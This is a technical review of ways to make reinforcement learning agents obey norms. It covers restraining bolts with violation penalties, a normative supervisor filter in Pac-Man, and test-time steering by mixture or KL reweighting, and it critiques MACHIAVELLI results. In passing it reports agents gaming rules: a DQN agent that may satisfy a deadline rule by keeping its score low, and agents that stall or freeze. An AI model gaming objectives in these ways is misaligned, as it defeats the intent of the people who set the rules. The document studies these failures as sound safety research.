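Some rules can't be checked one step at a time. Whether a merchant has obeyed "reach the market before sunset" depends on what has happened since the merchant left home. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) deal with such rules by adapting the restraining bolt, an earlier technique named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

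They write the conditions for violating a rule in a logic of time, and a program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. For the market rule, the automaton starts in a waiting state and moves to a pending state when the merchant leaves home. Reaching the market returns it to waiting. If the sun sets while the rule is pending, the automaton reaches a violation and the agent pays a penalty r. Each rule i has its own penalty, so the agent learns from:

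R′ = R − (the sum of rᵢ over all rules violated at this step)

The agent sees each automaton's state along with the state of the game, so it can learn that delay is risky while a deadline is pending and harmless otherwise. After a violation the automaton resets, and breaking the rule again brings another penalty of r. In one test, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but avoided a second, optional one. Without the reset, entering the second area would have brought no further penalty, since the merchant had already broken the rule.

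A second automaton handles exceptions by cancelling the penalty. The merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but this automaton gave the 100 points back if the merchant had no wood yet. With this exception, the merchant cut wood exactly once.

### Why rewarding compliance backfires

The original restraining bolt rewarded the agent for satisfying a rule. This causes trouble because most rules are conditional, and a conditional statement is logically true whenever its condition is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule also earns the reward whenever there are no pedestrians, so it has a reason to prolong its journey.

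Neufeld and colleagues work through a case in which no reward is the right size. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for selling it. A rule forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives r at every step that doesn't break it. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and has three options:

- Obey the rule, collect only ore and sell it. The journey takes 10 steps and earns r at each.
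- Cut wood as well, which earns more from sales but forgoes r at one step.
- Stay in the dangerous area, failing to escape 15 times. This earns r at 15 steps and costs 50 points at the end.

With γ at 0.9, no value of r makes obeying better than both cutting wood and staying put. Obeying is better than cutting wood only if r is above 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14, but it is better than staying put only if r is below 59.99, because a larger reward makes the extra steps worth more than the sale.

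A penalty for violations solves the problem. Neither the merchant who obeys nor the one who stays put is penalized, so selling the ore is clearly better than staying put, and any penalty above 103.14 prevents wood-cutting.

### Computing the penalties from a priority order

Penalties can still make an agent stall if the task requires a violation. In a 2025 follow-up, the only route to the market led through a dangerous area, and a merchant whose only rule was to avoid danger circled its home until time ran out. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, therefore lets the designer rank the rules. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each rule, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The researchers prove that an agent that learns the best policy for these penalties minimises violations of the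 top rule first, then of the second, and so on.

They ranked reaching the market by sunset above avoiding danger. The algorithm returned a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The more important rule has the smaller penalty, presumably because the profit from selling goods already draws the merchant to the market. The right penalty therefore depends on both how serious a violation is and how tempting it is, so it is hard to set by intuition.

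The computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for just two rules in a small grid, and it would not have been feasible for Pac-Man.

### Restraining bolts with deep learning

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaced this computation with a search. Its maze measured 5 by 18 squares and contained 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. It used two standard algorithms: DQN, in which a neural network estimates Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly in small steps. The agents received 83 features of the game and the states of the automata.

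For each set of rules, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They trained five agents per combination and tested each for 1,000 games. For the vegan rule, larger penalties reduced both violations and score until the two levelled off. The selected penalty was 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each for 10,000 games, so that a lucky result in the search could not inflate the final numbers.

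| Rules | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 ghosts eaten | 84.2 | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 ghosts eaten | 85.2 | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93.1 | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89.2 | 839 |
| Only blue ghosts allowed | DQN | 0.053 | 89.9 | 1,214 |
| Only blue ghosts allowed | PPO | 0.024 | 87.7 | 963 |

Both algorithms practically eliminated ghost-eating under the vegan rule. Two other methods, which rely on a hand-built model of the game, had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, though they used less training. When blue ghosts were allowed, these methods did about as well, with 0.03 and 0.05 violations per game. PPO broke this rule less often than DQN, but it ate far fewer of the permitted blue ghosts, 0.73 per game compared with 1.90. The researchers suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

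They also tested a "hungry" rule that conflicts with veganism. It required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points and took priority over veganism, so the ideal was to eat exactly one. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in 4 per cent of games. DQN missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games, won only 18 per cent and averaged 44 points. In about half of its games, DQN neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry rule, which is possible only if it never reached 100 points. Some of these games may have ended in an early death, but an agent could also learn to satisfy the rule by keeping its score below 100.

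When the agents had to learn from images of the game, the vegan rule still worked, but training failed for the conflicting rules. The researchers blame the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being punished for it. In all these experiments, the game reported which ghosts Pac-Man had eaten, so the judge was in effect an oracle.

### How strict priority can paralyse an agent

The researchers also abandoned the strict ranking of the 2025 version. They give the example of a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions. Because driving always carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking would keep the car in the garage, however small the risk and however important the journey. The agent in the lizard scene would also stand still if walking on had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a violation, because the Q_ethics of walking on would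 be −0.001, which is below the threshold of 0.

Neufeld had already seen this in 2022, when the agent with the lexicographic rule never moved from its starting position in the larger Pac-Man maze. The same rule worked in the tiny maze, probably because the stored values of several safe moves could tie at exactly 0, leaving the task reward to decide between them. Estimates computed from features almost never tie, so the task reward rarely affects the choice.

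The 2026 search therefore used a softer ranking to choose between penalties. Each candidate policy received up to 1 point for its game score, up to b points for complying with the lower rule and up to b² for complying with the higher one. A gain of one percentage point in compliance with the higher rule offsets a loss of ten percentage points on the lower rule when b is 10, and a loss of a hundred when b is 100, which is close to strict priority.

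Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b with the hungry rule ranked above the ban on eating orange ghosts. Raising b improved compliance with the hungry rule only slightly but sharply increased violations of the ban, so they preferred the smaller b.

The softer ranking only selects the penalties. The agent still learns from a weighted sum, so it cannot learn a compromise like tossing the lizard aside, no matter how long the search runs.

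## How do test-time methods change a policy that is already trained?

A test-time method changes only which action the trained agent takes. At each decision, it uses the base policy's probabilities for the available actions and a judge's scores for them. It can delete the harmful actions (a filter), average the base policy's probabilities with the judge's (a mixture), or multiply each base-policy probability by a factor that shrinks as the action's expected harm grows (reweighting).

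Suppose a scene offers three actions, A, B and C, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and only A is harmful. Softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A judge that ignored the task would assign the actions probabilities of about 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50.

| Method | A, harmful (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 67 | 24 | 9 | 1.58 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 34 | 37 | 29 | 1.05 |
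| Reweighting, A multiplied by exp(−2) | 21 | 58 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Filter | 0 | 73 | 27 | 0.73 |

The methods in the table treat the harmless actions, B and C, differently. The filter and reweighting keep them in the base policy's proportions, about 2.7 to 1. The mixture moves their probabilities closer together because the judge rates them equally, so C rises from 9 to 29 per cent although it is worth nothing. The table's settings are arbitrary, so it doesn't show which method is best.

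The percentages also apply only if the agent picks its action at random with these probabilities. An agent that always took the most probable action would choose B under all three methods.

### Removing the forbidden actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a filter called a "normative supervisor" in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and tested it more extensively in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). The filter sits between the part of the agent that observes the scene and the part that chooses an action. It uses the same kind of theorem prover that Neufeld later used to set penalties during training.

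At every step, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are edible, and the moves available. It passes these to the prover along with the rules. One rule counts moving north as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach of the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious because the ghosts move at random. The prover works out which moves the rules forbid, the supervisor deletes them, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

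When every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by assuming that the agent is obliged to make it, then subtracting the number of rules this assumption overrides from the number that apply. The agent makes the move with the highest score, using Q-values to break ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that the norm that conflicts with the fewest others should prevail. The score gives every rule equal weight, so a designer who thinks killing is worse than lying has to express that in the rules.

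The designer can also write rules that apply only after another rule has been broken. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. When edible ghosts closed in from both sides, the supervisor had previously allowed several moves because they were equally bad, but with the new rule it allowed only standing still.

### The filter in Pac-Man

The maze measured 20 by 11 squares and contained 97 food pellets and two ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues trained one policy that learned to hunt edible ghosts for points, and another that could not tell edible ghosts from dangerous ones and so avoided both. They trained each policy for 250 games and then tested it on 1,000 games under each set of rules.

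| Policy | Rules in the filter | Games won (%) | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-hunting | None | 90.9 | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ghost-hunting | Eat no ghosts | 90.7 | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Ghost-hunting | Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3 | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Ghost-hunting | Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9 | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
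| Ghost-avoiding | None | 90.5 | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Ghost-avoiding | Eat no ghosts | 91.4 | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The filter cut the hunting policy's ghost-eating by about 98 per cent and barely changed how often it won. The score fell by 398 points, mostly because the agent gave up the points for eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues compare this with an agent that another group had trained to follow the vegan rule in the same maze. The trained agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points over 100 games, so it scored slightly higher than the filtered agent while eating about as many ghosts.

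To permit orange ghosts, the researchers only had to delete one rule from the filter, leaving the policy unchanged. Unlike Neufeld's trained agent, this policy does not need information about the ghosts' colour, because only the supervisor uses it.

With the filter, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in the longer test of 1,000 games. He had eaten none in the first test of 100 games, which had suggested that the filter could stop ghost-eating completely. Neufeld and colleagues found that nearly all the forced violations happened when Pac-Man was caught between two edible ghosts in a corridor or a corner. They proved that the only other possible trap is a dead end with a ghost at its entrance.

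Pac-Man gets into these traps because the filter checks only one move ahead. It lets the agent eat a power pellet and intervenes only when an edible ghost is within reach. The researchers tried forbidding the cells that contain power pellets. That ended the ghost-eating, but Pac-Man won only 13.9 per cent of its games, even though it doesn't need power pellets to win. One reason was that the policy had learned its Q-values while free to go anywhere, so Pac-Man still headed for the forbidden cells. When the filter removed that move, the next-best move was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught it.

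In another experiment, the ban lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. There were 55 violations in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the ordinary vegan rule. The researchers call this a significant increase, but the difference could easily be chance. They suggest that the extra ghost points influenced the agent's learning. If so, the agent was still learning while the filter was running, and the policy was not strictly fixed.

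A filter works only if it correctly identifies which moves to forbid. In an early test where Pac-Man was forbidden only from eating blue ghosts, it entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment as a blue ghost and ate it. The prover had not forbidden the move because the ghost was not yet edible when Pac-Man chose it. Forbidding too much also causes failures. When the researchers marked whole regions around the power pellets as dangerous, they also cut off food that Pac-Man needed, and it lost every game. A filter removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses, so even a very valuable move is ruled out when the reason for forbidding it is doubtful.

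### Averaging the policy with a judge

Mujtaba and colleagues mix two action distributions, π(a) = (1 − α) P_base(a) + α P_judge(a), which keeps every action available. P_base is the softmax of the agent's Q-values, or the agent's own action probabilities if it already produces them. They build P_judge from text classifiers, one for each kind of harm, such as killing or deception.

Each classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a language model chosen because it takes little compute to run. It reads the scene and one of the choices. The training data came from games that the agent would not be tested on and excluded examples on which the annotators disagreed. Harmful choices are rare; roughly 100 examples involved killing, and almost 20,000 did not. Each classifier was therefore trained on equal numbers of examples with and without the harm it detects. The priority was recall, the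 share of harmful choices that a classifier catches. Recall averaged 90 per cent, but the trade-off was many false alarms.

A classifier's raw output for an action is a *logit*, C(a), which is 0 when harm is as likely as not and rises as harm becomes more likely. Mujtaba and colleagues turn the logits into a policy as follows:

P_judge(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ softmax( sᵢ Cᵢ(a) )

N is the number of kinds of harm, and the sign sᵢ is −1 for something the agent should avoid and +1 for something it should seek. If the logits for A, B and C are 2, −2 and −2, the classifier's estimated chance of harm is 88 per cent for A and 12 per cent each for B and C. Flipping the signs of the logits and applying softmax gives 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50, the judge's probabilities in the example.

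This step compares the actions in a scene only with one another, so it ignores how harmful they are overall. If all three actions are equally harmless, the judge's policy gives each a probability of one third, and mixing with α at 0.5 changes the base policy's probabilities from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 50, 29 and 21. The agent then loses reward in a scene that raises no moral question. This probably helps explain why, with α at 1, Mujtaba and colleagues' agents scored about as many points as an agent choosing at random.

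Softmax also magnifies small differences between logits. Suppose one action has a 5 per cent chance of harm and the only alternative has a 0.25 per cent chance. Most people would call both fairly safe, but the judge's policy picks the alternative about 95 times in 100.

Averaging over several kinds of harm weakens the steering against each one. If there are ten classifiers and only the one for killing distinguishes action A from the others, the other nine each give A a probability of one third. The judge's overall probability for A is then 0.30, instead of the 0.01 from the killing classifier alone, and the mixture with α at 0.5 gives A a probability of 48 per cent instead of 34. Mujtaba and colleagues mostly steered against one kind of harm at a time. They combined at most two, with equal weights, and left unequal weights to future work.

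### Why a mixture cannot rule anything out

In a mixture, the judge's policy chooses the action with probability α. The rest of the time, the base policy chooses it without moral correction. An action's probability therefore never falls below (1 − α) times its old value, however confidently the judge classifies it as harmful.

In the example, the floor is 33 per cent when α is 0.5. When α is 0.9, the agent still takes the harmful action about 7.5 per cent of the time, and over ten such scenes it is more likely than not to do so at least once. The floor disappears only when α is 1, and then the base policy has no influence.

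Mixing the two policies can also make the agent take actions that the base policy never takes. If the judge's policy gives such an action a probability of 50 per cent, a mixture with α at 0.5 takes it a quarter of the time. This is useful if the agent has learned to ignore the only decent option, but less useful if it ignores the option because it leads to disaster.

Mujtaba and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues for this kind of averaging, but that paper multiplies probabilities, which would give the harmful action a probability of about 4 per cent instead of the 34 per cent from averaging. Griffith and colleagues also compared their method with Control Sharing, which is closer to a mixture because the agent sometimes takes the action with the best human feedback and otherwise follows its own policy. With perfect feedback after every action, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and Control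 Sharing scored 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback.

That result does not show which rule is better for ethics, because the agents were still learning and the feedback was about how to win. Griffith and colleagues justify multiplication as the best way to combine independent evidence about which action is optimal. A task policy and a moral judge evaluate actions by different criteria, so multiplying them needs another justification.

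### Reweighting as the best policy within a limit

One justification starts from what the designer wants: as much ethical improvement as possible without departing too far from a policy that is good at the task. Let Q_ethics(a) be the estimated long-run ethical value of an action, with harm counted as negative. The departure from the base policy π to a new policy p is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

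KL(p, π) = Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / π(a) ]

It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows quickly when p favours actions that π rarely takes. The designer chooses p to maximise:

Σ p(a) Q_ethics(a) − β KL(p, π)

Here β sets the penalty for departing from the trained policy. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the average divergence, and β then arises as the multiplier that enforces that limit, much as λ enforced the budget for violations.

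At the best p, the designer can gain nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another. The marginal gain from each action must therefore be the same:

Q_ethics(a) − β ln [ p(a) / π(a) ] − β = constant

Solving for ln p(a) gives:

ln p(a) = ln π(a) + Q_ethics(a)/β + another constant

Taking the exponential of both sides, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the reweighted policy:

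π′(a) = π(a) exp( Q_ethics(a)/β ) / Σ π(b) exp( Q_ethics(b)/β )

The denominator sums over all available actions b. The solution is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere), which gives the objective a single peak.

In the example, Q_ethics is −2 for action A and 0 for the others, and β is 1. The weight of A falls from 0.67 to 0.09, which equals the weight of C. After rescaling, A and C each have a probability of 21 per cent. A smaller β makes the correction stronger, and as β grows, the agent returns to its base policy.

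The derivation also shows that reweighting lowers the probability of the harmful action more than the mixture does for the same KL divergence from the base policy. At a divergence of 0.27, the mixture (with α at 0.5) leaves that probability at 34 per cent, and a reweighted policy leaves it at 31 per cent. The difference is modest. It arises because the mixture also shifts probability from B to C for no ethical reason, which reweighting avoids.

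When the base policy is a softmax over Q-values, multiplying an action's weight by exp(−2) is the same as subtracting 2 from its Q-value. Reweighting then amounts to applying the harm penalty, or a weighted sum with w = 1/β, after training. Reweighting is more general because it requires only the base policy's probabilities, and Q_ethics can include later harm. Griffith and colleagues' multiplication is also a special case, in which Q_ethics is the logarithm of the judge's probability and β is 1.

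Reweighting cannot make an agent take an action that has zero probability under the base policy, because zero times any factor is still zero. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, all the others have zero probability and reweighting changes nothing. The designer first has to soften the policy, for example by applying softmax to its Q-values. Even then, an action with a probability of one in a million needs an advantage of about 14 in Q_ethics/β to become as likely as the agent's most probable action. Siddique and colleagues count it as a strength that steering cannot introduce actions the base policy never takes, but it is a weakness if those include the honest ones.

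### Why reweighting is only one step of improvement

The formula gives the best policy only in a limited sense, because Q_ethics depends on what the agent does afterwards, and Siddique and colleagues estimate it for the base policy. The reweighted agent therefore chooses its current action as if it will follow the base policy from the next step on. *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (2020) describes this kind of reweighting as a one-step improvement for the same reason.

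In the lizard example, this estimate can overstate the harm of picking the lizard up. After picking it up, the base policy kills the lizard 95 per cent of the time. Suppose killing has a Q_ethics of −5 and β is 1. Under the base policy, picking the lizard up then has a Q_ethics of about −4.8. But the reweighted agent would kill the lizard only 11 per cent of the time, so the expected harm from picking it up is about −0.6. The estimated harm is therefore about eight times too large, and the agent may pass up a harmless reward that requires holding the lizard.

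The designer can correct this by estimating Q_ethics again for the reweighted policy, reweighting again, and repeating. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) proves that one such step never lowers an action value, and raises some unless the policy already has the right form. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that repeating the two steps leads to the optimal policy when the number of actions is finite. Both theorems assume that the action values include a penalty for departing from the reference policy and that the designer knows these values exactly, so the guarantees don't apply to an estimated Q_ethics.

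The fully optimal policy has the same exponential form (*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, 2025) but different values in the exponent. The designer computes these values backwards from the final step, assuming at each step that the agent will also choose well later. This requires either a model of the environment or more training, which test-time methods are meant to avoid.

Siddique and colleagues make another approximation in their derivation by averaging over the states that the base policy visits, although a steered agent will visit others. The approximation is good while the two policies stay close, which is one reason for the limit on KL divergence.

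### How QFair estimates long-run effects

Reweighting requires a *critic*, a learned model that estimates an action's long-run effect. Siddique and colleagues built one called QFair, which deals with fairness between several beneficiaries rather than harm. In one of their simulations, an agent manages populations of sea otters and abalone, and the base policy has learned to maximise the total number of animals even if one species does badly.

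They measure fairness with a *welfare function* that sorts the beneficiaries' totals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the greatest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, totals of 10 and 2 have a welfare of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Giving one more unit to the poorer beneficiary raises welfare to 5.1, whereas giving it to the richer one raises it only to 4.7. If the totals were reversed, the fair action would be to give the unit to the other beneficiary, even if the current scene looked the same.

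QFair therefore receives each beneficiary's running total along with the current state. The reward for each step is the change in welfare it causes, 0.7 or 0.3 in this example. These changes add up to the episode's final welfare, so an ordinary Q-learning-style method can handle a goal that depends on the whole history.

The critic learns offline, from recordings:

1. The researchers run the fixed base policy and mix in a few random actions. Without these, a policy that nearly always does the same thing would provide no evidence about the alternatives.
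2. They add the running totals and the change in welfare to each recorded step.
3. They train a small neural network on these records with a method called Expected SARSA.

Expected SARSA uses the average value of the next actions, weighted by how often the recorded policy takes them, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state. QFair therefore estimates what will happen if the agent continues roughly as before, which is what the one-step formula requires.

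After training, the researchers freeze the critic too. At each decision, the agent updates its running totals, QFair scores every action, and the agent chooses from:

π′(a) = softmax( f_base(a) + λ f_fair(a) )

Here f_base is the base policy's score for the action, f_fair is QFair's score, and λ is the strength of the correction, equivalent to 1/β. In simulations, the correction made outcomes more even than they were under the base policies.

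The construction departs from the theory by rescaling QFair's scores in every scene to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps them comparable with the base policy's scores but removes information about how much is at stake. Scores of −0.01, 0 and 0 become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, and so do scores of −100, 0 and 0. This would be a serious flaw in a moral critic, because it would steer the agent away from a trivial lie as strongly as from a murder.

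The other is a mismatch between the stated goal and the rewards. Siddique and colleagues say they want to maximise the welfare of the average outcome, but QFair's rewards add up to the average of each episode's welfare. Suppose the agent gives all 10 units to the otters in half of the episodes and all 10 to the abalone in the other half. The average outcome is 5 each, with a welfare of 5, though each episode has a welfare of only 3. The agent is perfectly fair by the researchers' stated goal, but QFair's training treats it as unfair.

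QFair also needs each beneficiary's reward separately while the agent is in use. Games that return only a total score, or points without moral labels, do not provide this. An ethical version of QFair would need a judge to supply the missing numbers at every step, both in the recordings and, if the critic tracks past harm, during play.

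## Which did better when the two were compared on the same games?

Mujtaba and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten MACHIAVELLI games, and neither did better on both points and violations. Their training-time agent, RL-AC, kept 93 per cent of the base policy's points. An agent steered at test time with α at 0.5 kept 53 per cent but committed slightly fewer violations. The researchers concluded that steering was the more ethical method, but some runs in their appendix cast doubt on this.

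### How the comparison worked

To save training time, Mujtaba and colleagues left out two games with more than 2,000 scenes. They also left out any game that lacked one of the ten common types of violation. For each of the ten games they chose, which included *Battlemage* and *Undercover Agent*, they trained one agent for reward alone and one RL-AC agent with harm penalties. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps and then played its game ten times.

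The base agent was a "deep reinforcement relevance network", a design for text games that He, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. One neural network turns the scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each available choice. Combining the two lists gives the choice's Q-value.

Each steered agent's judge targeted one of the ten types of violation, one of the four kinds of power, or disutility. The violation totals for steered agents are therefore averages over ten agents with different targets, and the power totals are averages over four.

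| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violation score, all types | Power score | Violation score per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 | 5.5 |
| RL-AC | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 | 3.8 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 6.4 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 8.0 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 6.3 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2, told to score points | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 | 8.1 |
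| Llama 2, told to be good | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 | 7.8 |

The last column divides the violation score by the points, much as Hendrycks and colleagues divided immorality by progress in Jiminy Cricket. RL-AC does best on this measure. The agent steered with α at 0.5 does worse than the base policy, because steering reduced its points by 47 per cent but its violations by only 38 per cent.

With α at 1, the agent plays roughly at random but avoids one kind of act. The oracle also handled only one target at a time, so even perfect judgments reduced the total only to 82.3.

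The scores for each type of violation are easy to misread for the same reason. With α at 1, the reported scores of 50.4 for killing and 64.6 for deception come from two different agents, one steered away from killing and the other away from deception. No single agent achieved both. RL-AC's scores of 102.3 and 98.4, however, come from the same set of agents.

### The prompted language models

The other baselines were agents built on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. The original MACHIAVELLI experiments used GPT-4, but Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with an open model so that others could reproduce their results. In one prompt, they listed the game's achievements and asked for the choice that would help most in completing them and scoring points. In the "good" prompt, they asked the model to be altruistic, honest and humble, and to pick the choice that best fitted this description,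 without asking it to score points.

The good prompt lowered the violation score from 103.6 to 97.0. Agents asked to reason about each choice before selecting one scored 100.3 with the ordinary prompt and 97.5 with the good one. All four agents earned between 11.9 and 12.8 per cent of the points, about the same as random play, which earns 12.0. They are a weak baseline because they can't play the game, so beating them on ethics is little evidence about steering.

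### What the researchers concluded

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that an agent steered at test time behaves more ethically than the reward-trained agent, the language-model agents and the agent trained with a harm penalty. They emphasise that setting α to 0.5 lowered the violation score by 62 points and the power score by 67. They acknowledge that this also lowers reward, and elsewhere in the paper they more cautiously call steering comparable to RL-AC.

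The cautious description fits the totals better. RL-AC's violation score is only 5.6 points higher than that of the agents steered with α at 0.5, a small difference compared with the 62-point fall. The difference in reward is much larger, with RL-AC at 27.65 per cent and the steered agents at 15.6 per cent. On these figures, a designer who cared about both violations and reward would choose RL-AC. The steered agents also committed as many violations as a random player, so they can be called ethical only in comparison with the base policy, which scored 162.

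### Steering towards violations lowered the total too

The researchers also reversed the steering, so that the judge favoured the targeted violation, to show that their method offers control in both directions. These runs can also serve as a control experiment, because if the judge's ethical advice caused the fall from 162, the opposite advice should have kept the score high or raised it.

| Steering strength | Points, steered away from violations | Points, steered towards them | Violation score, steered away | Violation score, steered towards |
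|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 29.67 | 29.67 | 162.05 | 162.05 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 106.0 | 107.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 101.8 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 99.0 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 96.4 | 109.8 |

With α at 0.2, the weakest setting, the violation score fell by 56 points when the judge discouraged violations and by 54 when it encouraged them. With α at 0.8, it fell by 66 and 52 points respectively. So almost all of the fall at 0.2, and about four-fifths of it at 0.8, also occurred with a judge that encouraged violations. At 0.2, disutility was slightly higher for the agent meant to reduce it (117.9) than for the agent meant to increase it (112.3).

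Mujtaba and colleagues note that reversed steering affected the base agent less than it affected RL-AC. They suggest that the base agent was already committing many violations and that the judge's false alarms may have distorted the results. Either could explain why the score didn't rise much above 162, but not why it fell by more than 50 points.

### A likely cause: how the base agent chooses

The most plausible explanation is that the steered agents and the base agent chose their actions by different rules. This is an inference from the published scores, since the paper does not state how the base agent chose its actions.

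The steered agents draw their actions at random from a mixture that includes the softmax of the Q-values. If the base agent instead always took the choice with the highest Q-value, even very weak steering would change its behaviour a great deal. For example, if two choices had Q-values of 3 and 2, the base agent would always take the first, but a steered agent using softmax would take it only 73 per cent of the time, even before the judge had any influence.

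The scores have the sudden drop this would produce. Points fell by 10 between the base policy and α at 0.2, but only by about 2 for each further step of 0.2. Extending the line through the scores at 0.4 and 0.2 back to zero gives about 22 points, compared with the base policy's 29.67. The same calculation for violations gives 106 to 110, depending on the direction of steering, compared with the base policy's 162. An unsteered agent that sampled from softmax would probably have scored near the extrapolated values.

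The original design doesn't settle the question. He et al. used softmax in both training and testing, but first multiplied the Q-values by a scaling factor, set at 0.2 for one game and 1 for another. A large factor makes softmax pick the best choice almost every time. With a factor of 5, the 73 per cent in the example becomes 99 per cent. So the base agent could have used softmax and still been much more decisive than the steered agents.

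The base agent may also have used exactly the same softmax, and small disruptions may have added up. With α at 0.2, the judge makes one choice in five, so the base policy has only an 11 per cent chance of making ten choices in a row. The agent would therefore rarely complete a plan that needs all ten. It would lose points whichever actions the judge favoured, and it would also commit fewer of the violations that come late in the plan.

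### Does the length of the game matter?

An agent that plays for longer will have a higher violation score even if it misbehaves at the same rate. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows an agent's path through the scenes, and they mention that it can reveal loops, which make some games longer or shorter. An agent that always takes the highest-valued choice could repeat a loop many times and commit the same violation on each pass, while an agent with some randomness would soon leave the loop.

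The base policy's scores vary enormously between games, which a few long loops could explain. For trespassing, its mean across the ten games was 197, with a standard deviation of 325. Nine games at about 94 and one at about 1,120, for example, would give those figures. With α at 0.5, the mean was 93 and the standard deviation 22. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the base policy's variation to differences in how much the games reward unethical acts, which may also be part of the explanation.

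One extreme game can't account for all of the results, however. The researchers tested whether the steered agents scored lower than the base policy across the ten games, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test where the scores were not normally distributed. This test ranks the differences between paired scores, which limits the influence of a single huge difference. The reduction was statistically significant for most attributes, but not for trespassing, spying, stealing or money.

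These tests compare the steered agents only with the base policy, not with RL-AC or with agents steered in the opposite direction. They therefore can't show that steering is better than training or that the ethical advice caused the improvement.

The early-stopping check that Hendrycks and colleagues ran on Jiminy Cricket would have helped here. They also found that immorality rose steadily during an episode while progress slowed, so longer play alone worsened the ratio of harm to progress. On MACHIAVELLI, adding a run with α at 0 that samples from the same softmax as the steered agents, and counting violations per decision, would separate the explanations.

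RL-AC's improvement also calls for caution, because Mujtaba and colleagues trained only one RL-AC agent per game, and ten playthroughs of the same agent cannot show how much the result depends on luck in training. If a single game contributed most of the base policy's trespassing, an RL-AC agent that happened to learn a different route through that game could account for the whole improvement in the average. There is also no RL-AC agent trained with the penalty reversed. But RL-AC kept nearly all its points, so it did not lower its violation score by playing like a random agent.

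### Steering works on the targeted act

The evidence for steering is much stronger when the score covers only the act the judge targeted. Each row below compares two agents with α at 0.8, one steered away from the act and one towards it.

| Targeted act | Base policy | Steered away | Steered towards | Difference between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | 171.5 | 62.7 | 156.5 | 93.8 |
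| Deception | 141.8 | 70.6 | 158.8 | 88.2 |
| Non-physical harm | 184.8 | 72.4 | 153.8 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 180.5 | 75.5 | 145.9 | 70.4 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 74.1 | 144.4 | 70.3 |
| Manipulation | 167.2 | 75.2 | 140.0 | 64.8 |
| Spying | 130.3 | 81.4 | 134.2 | 52.8 |
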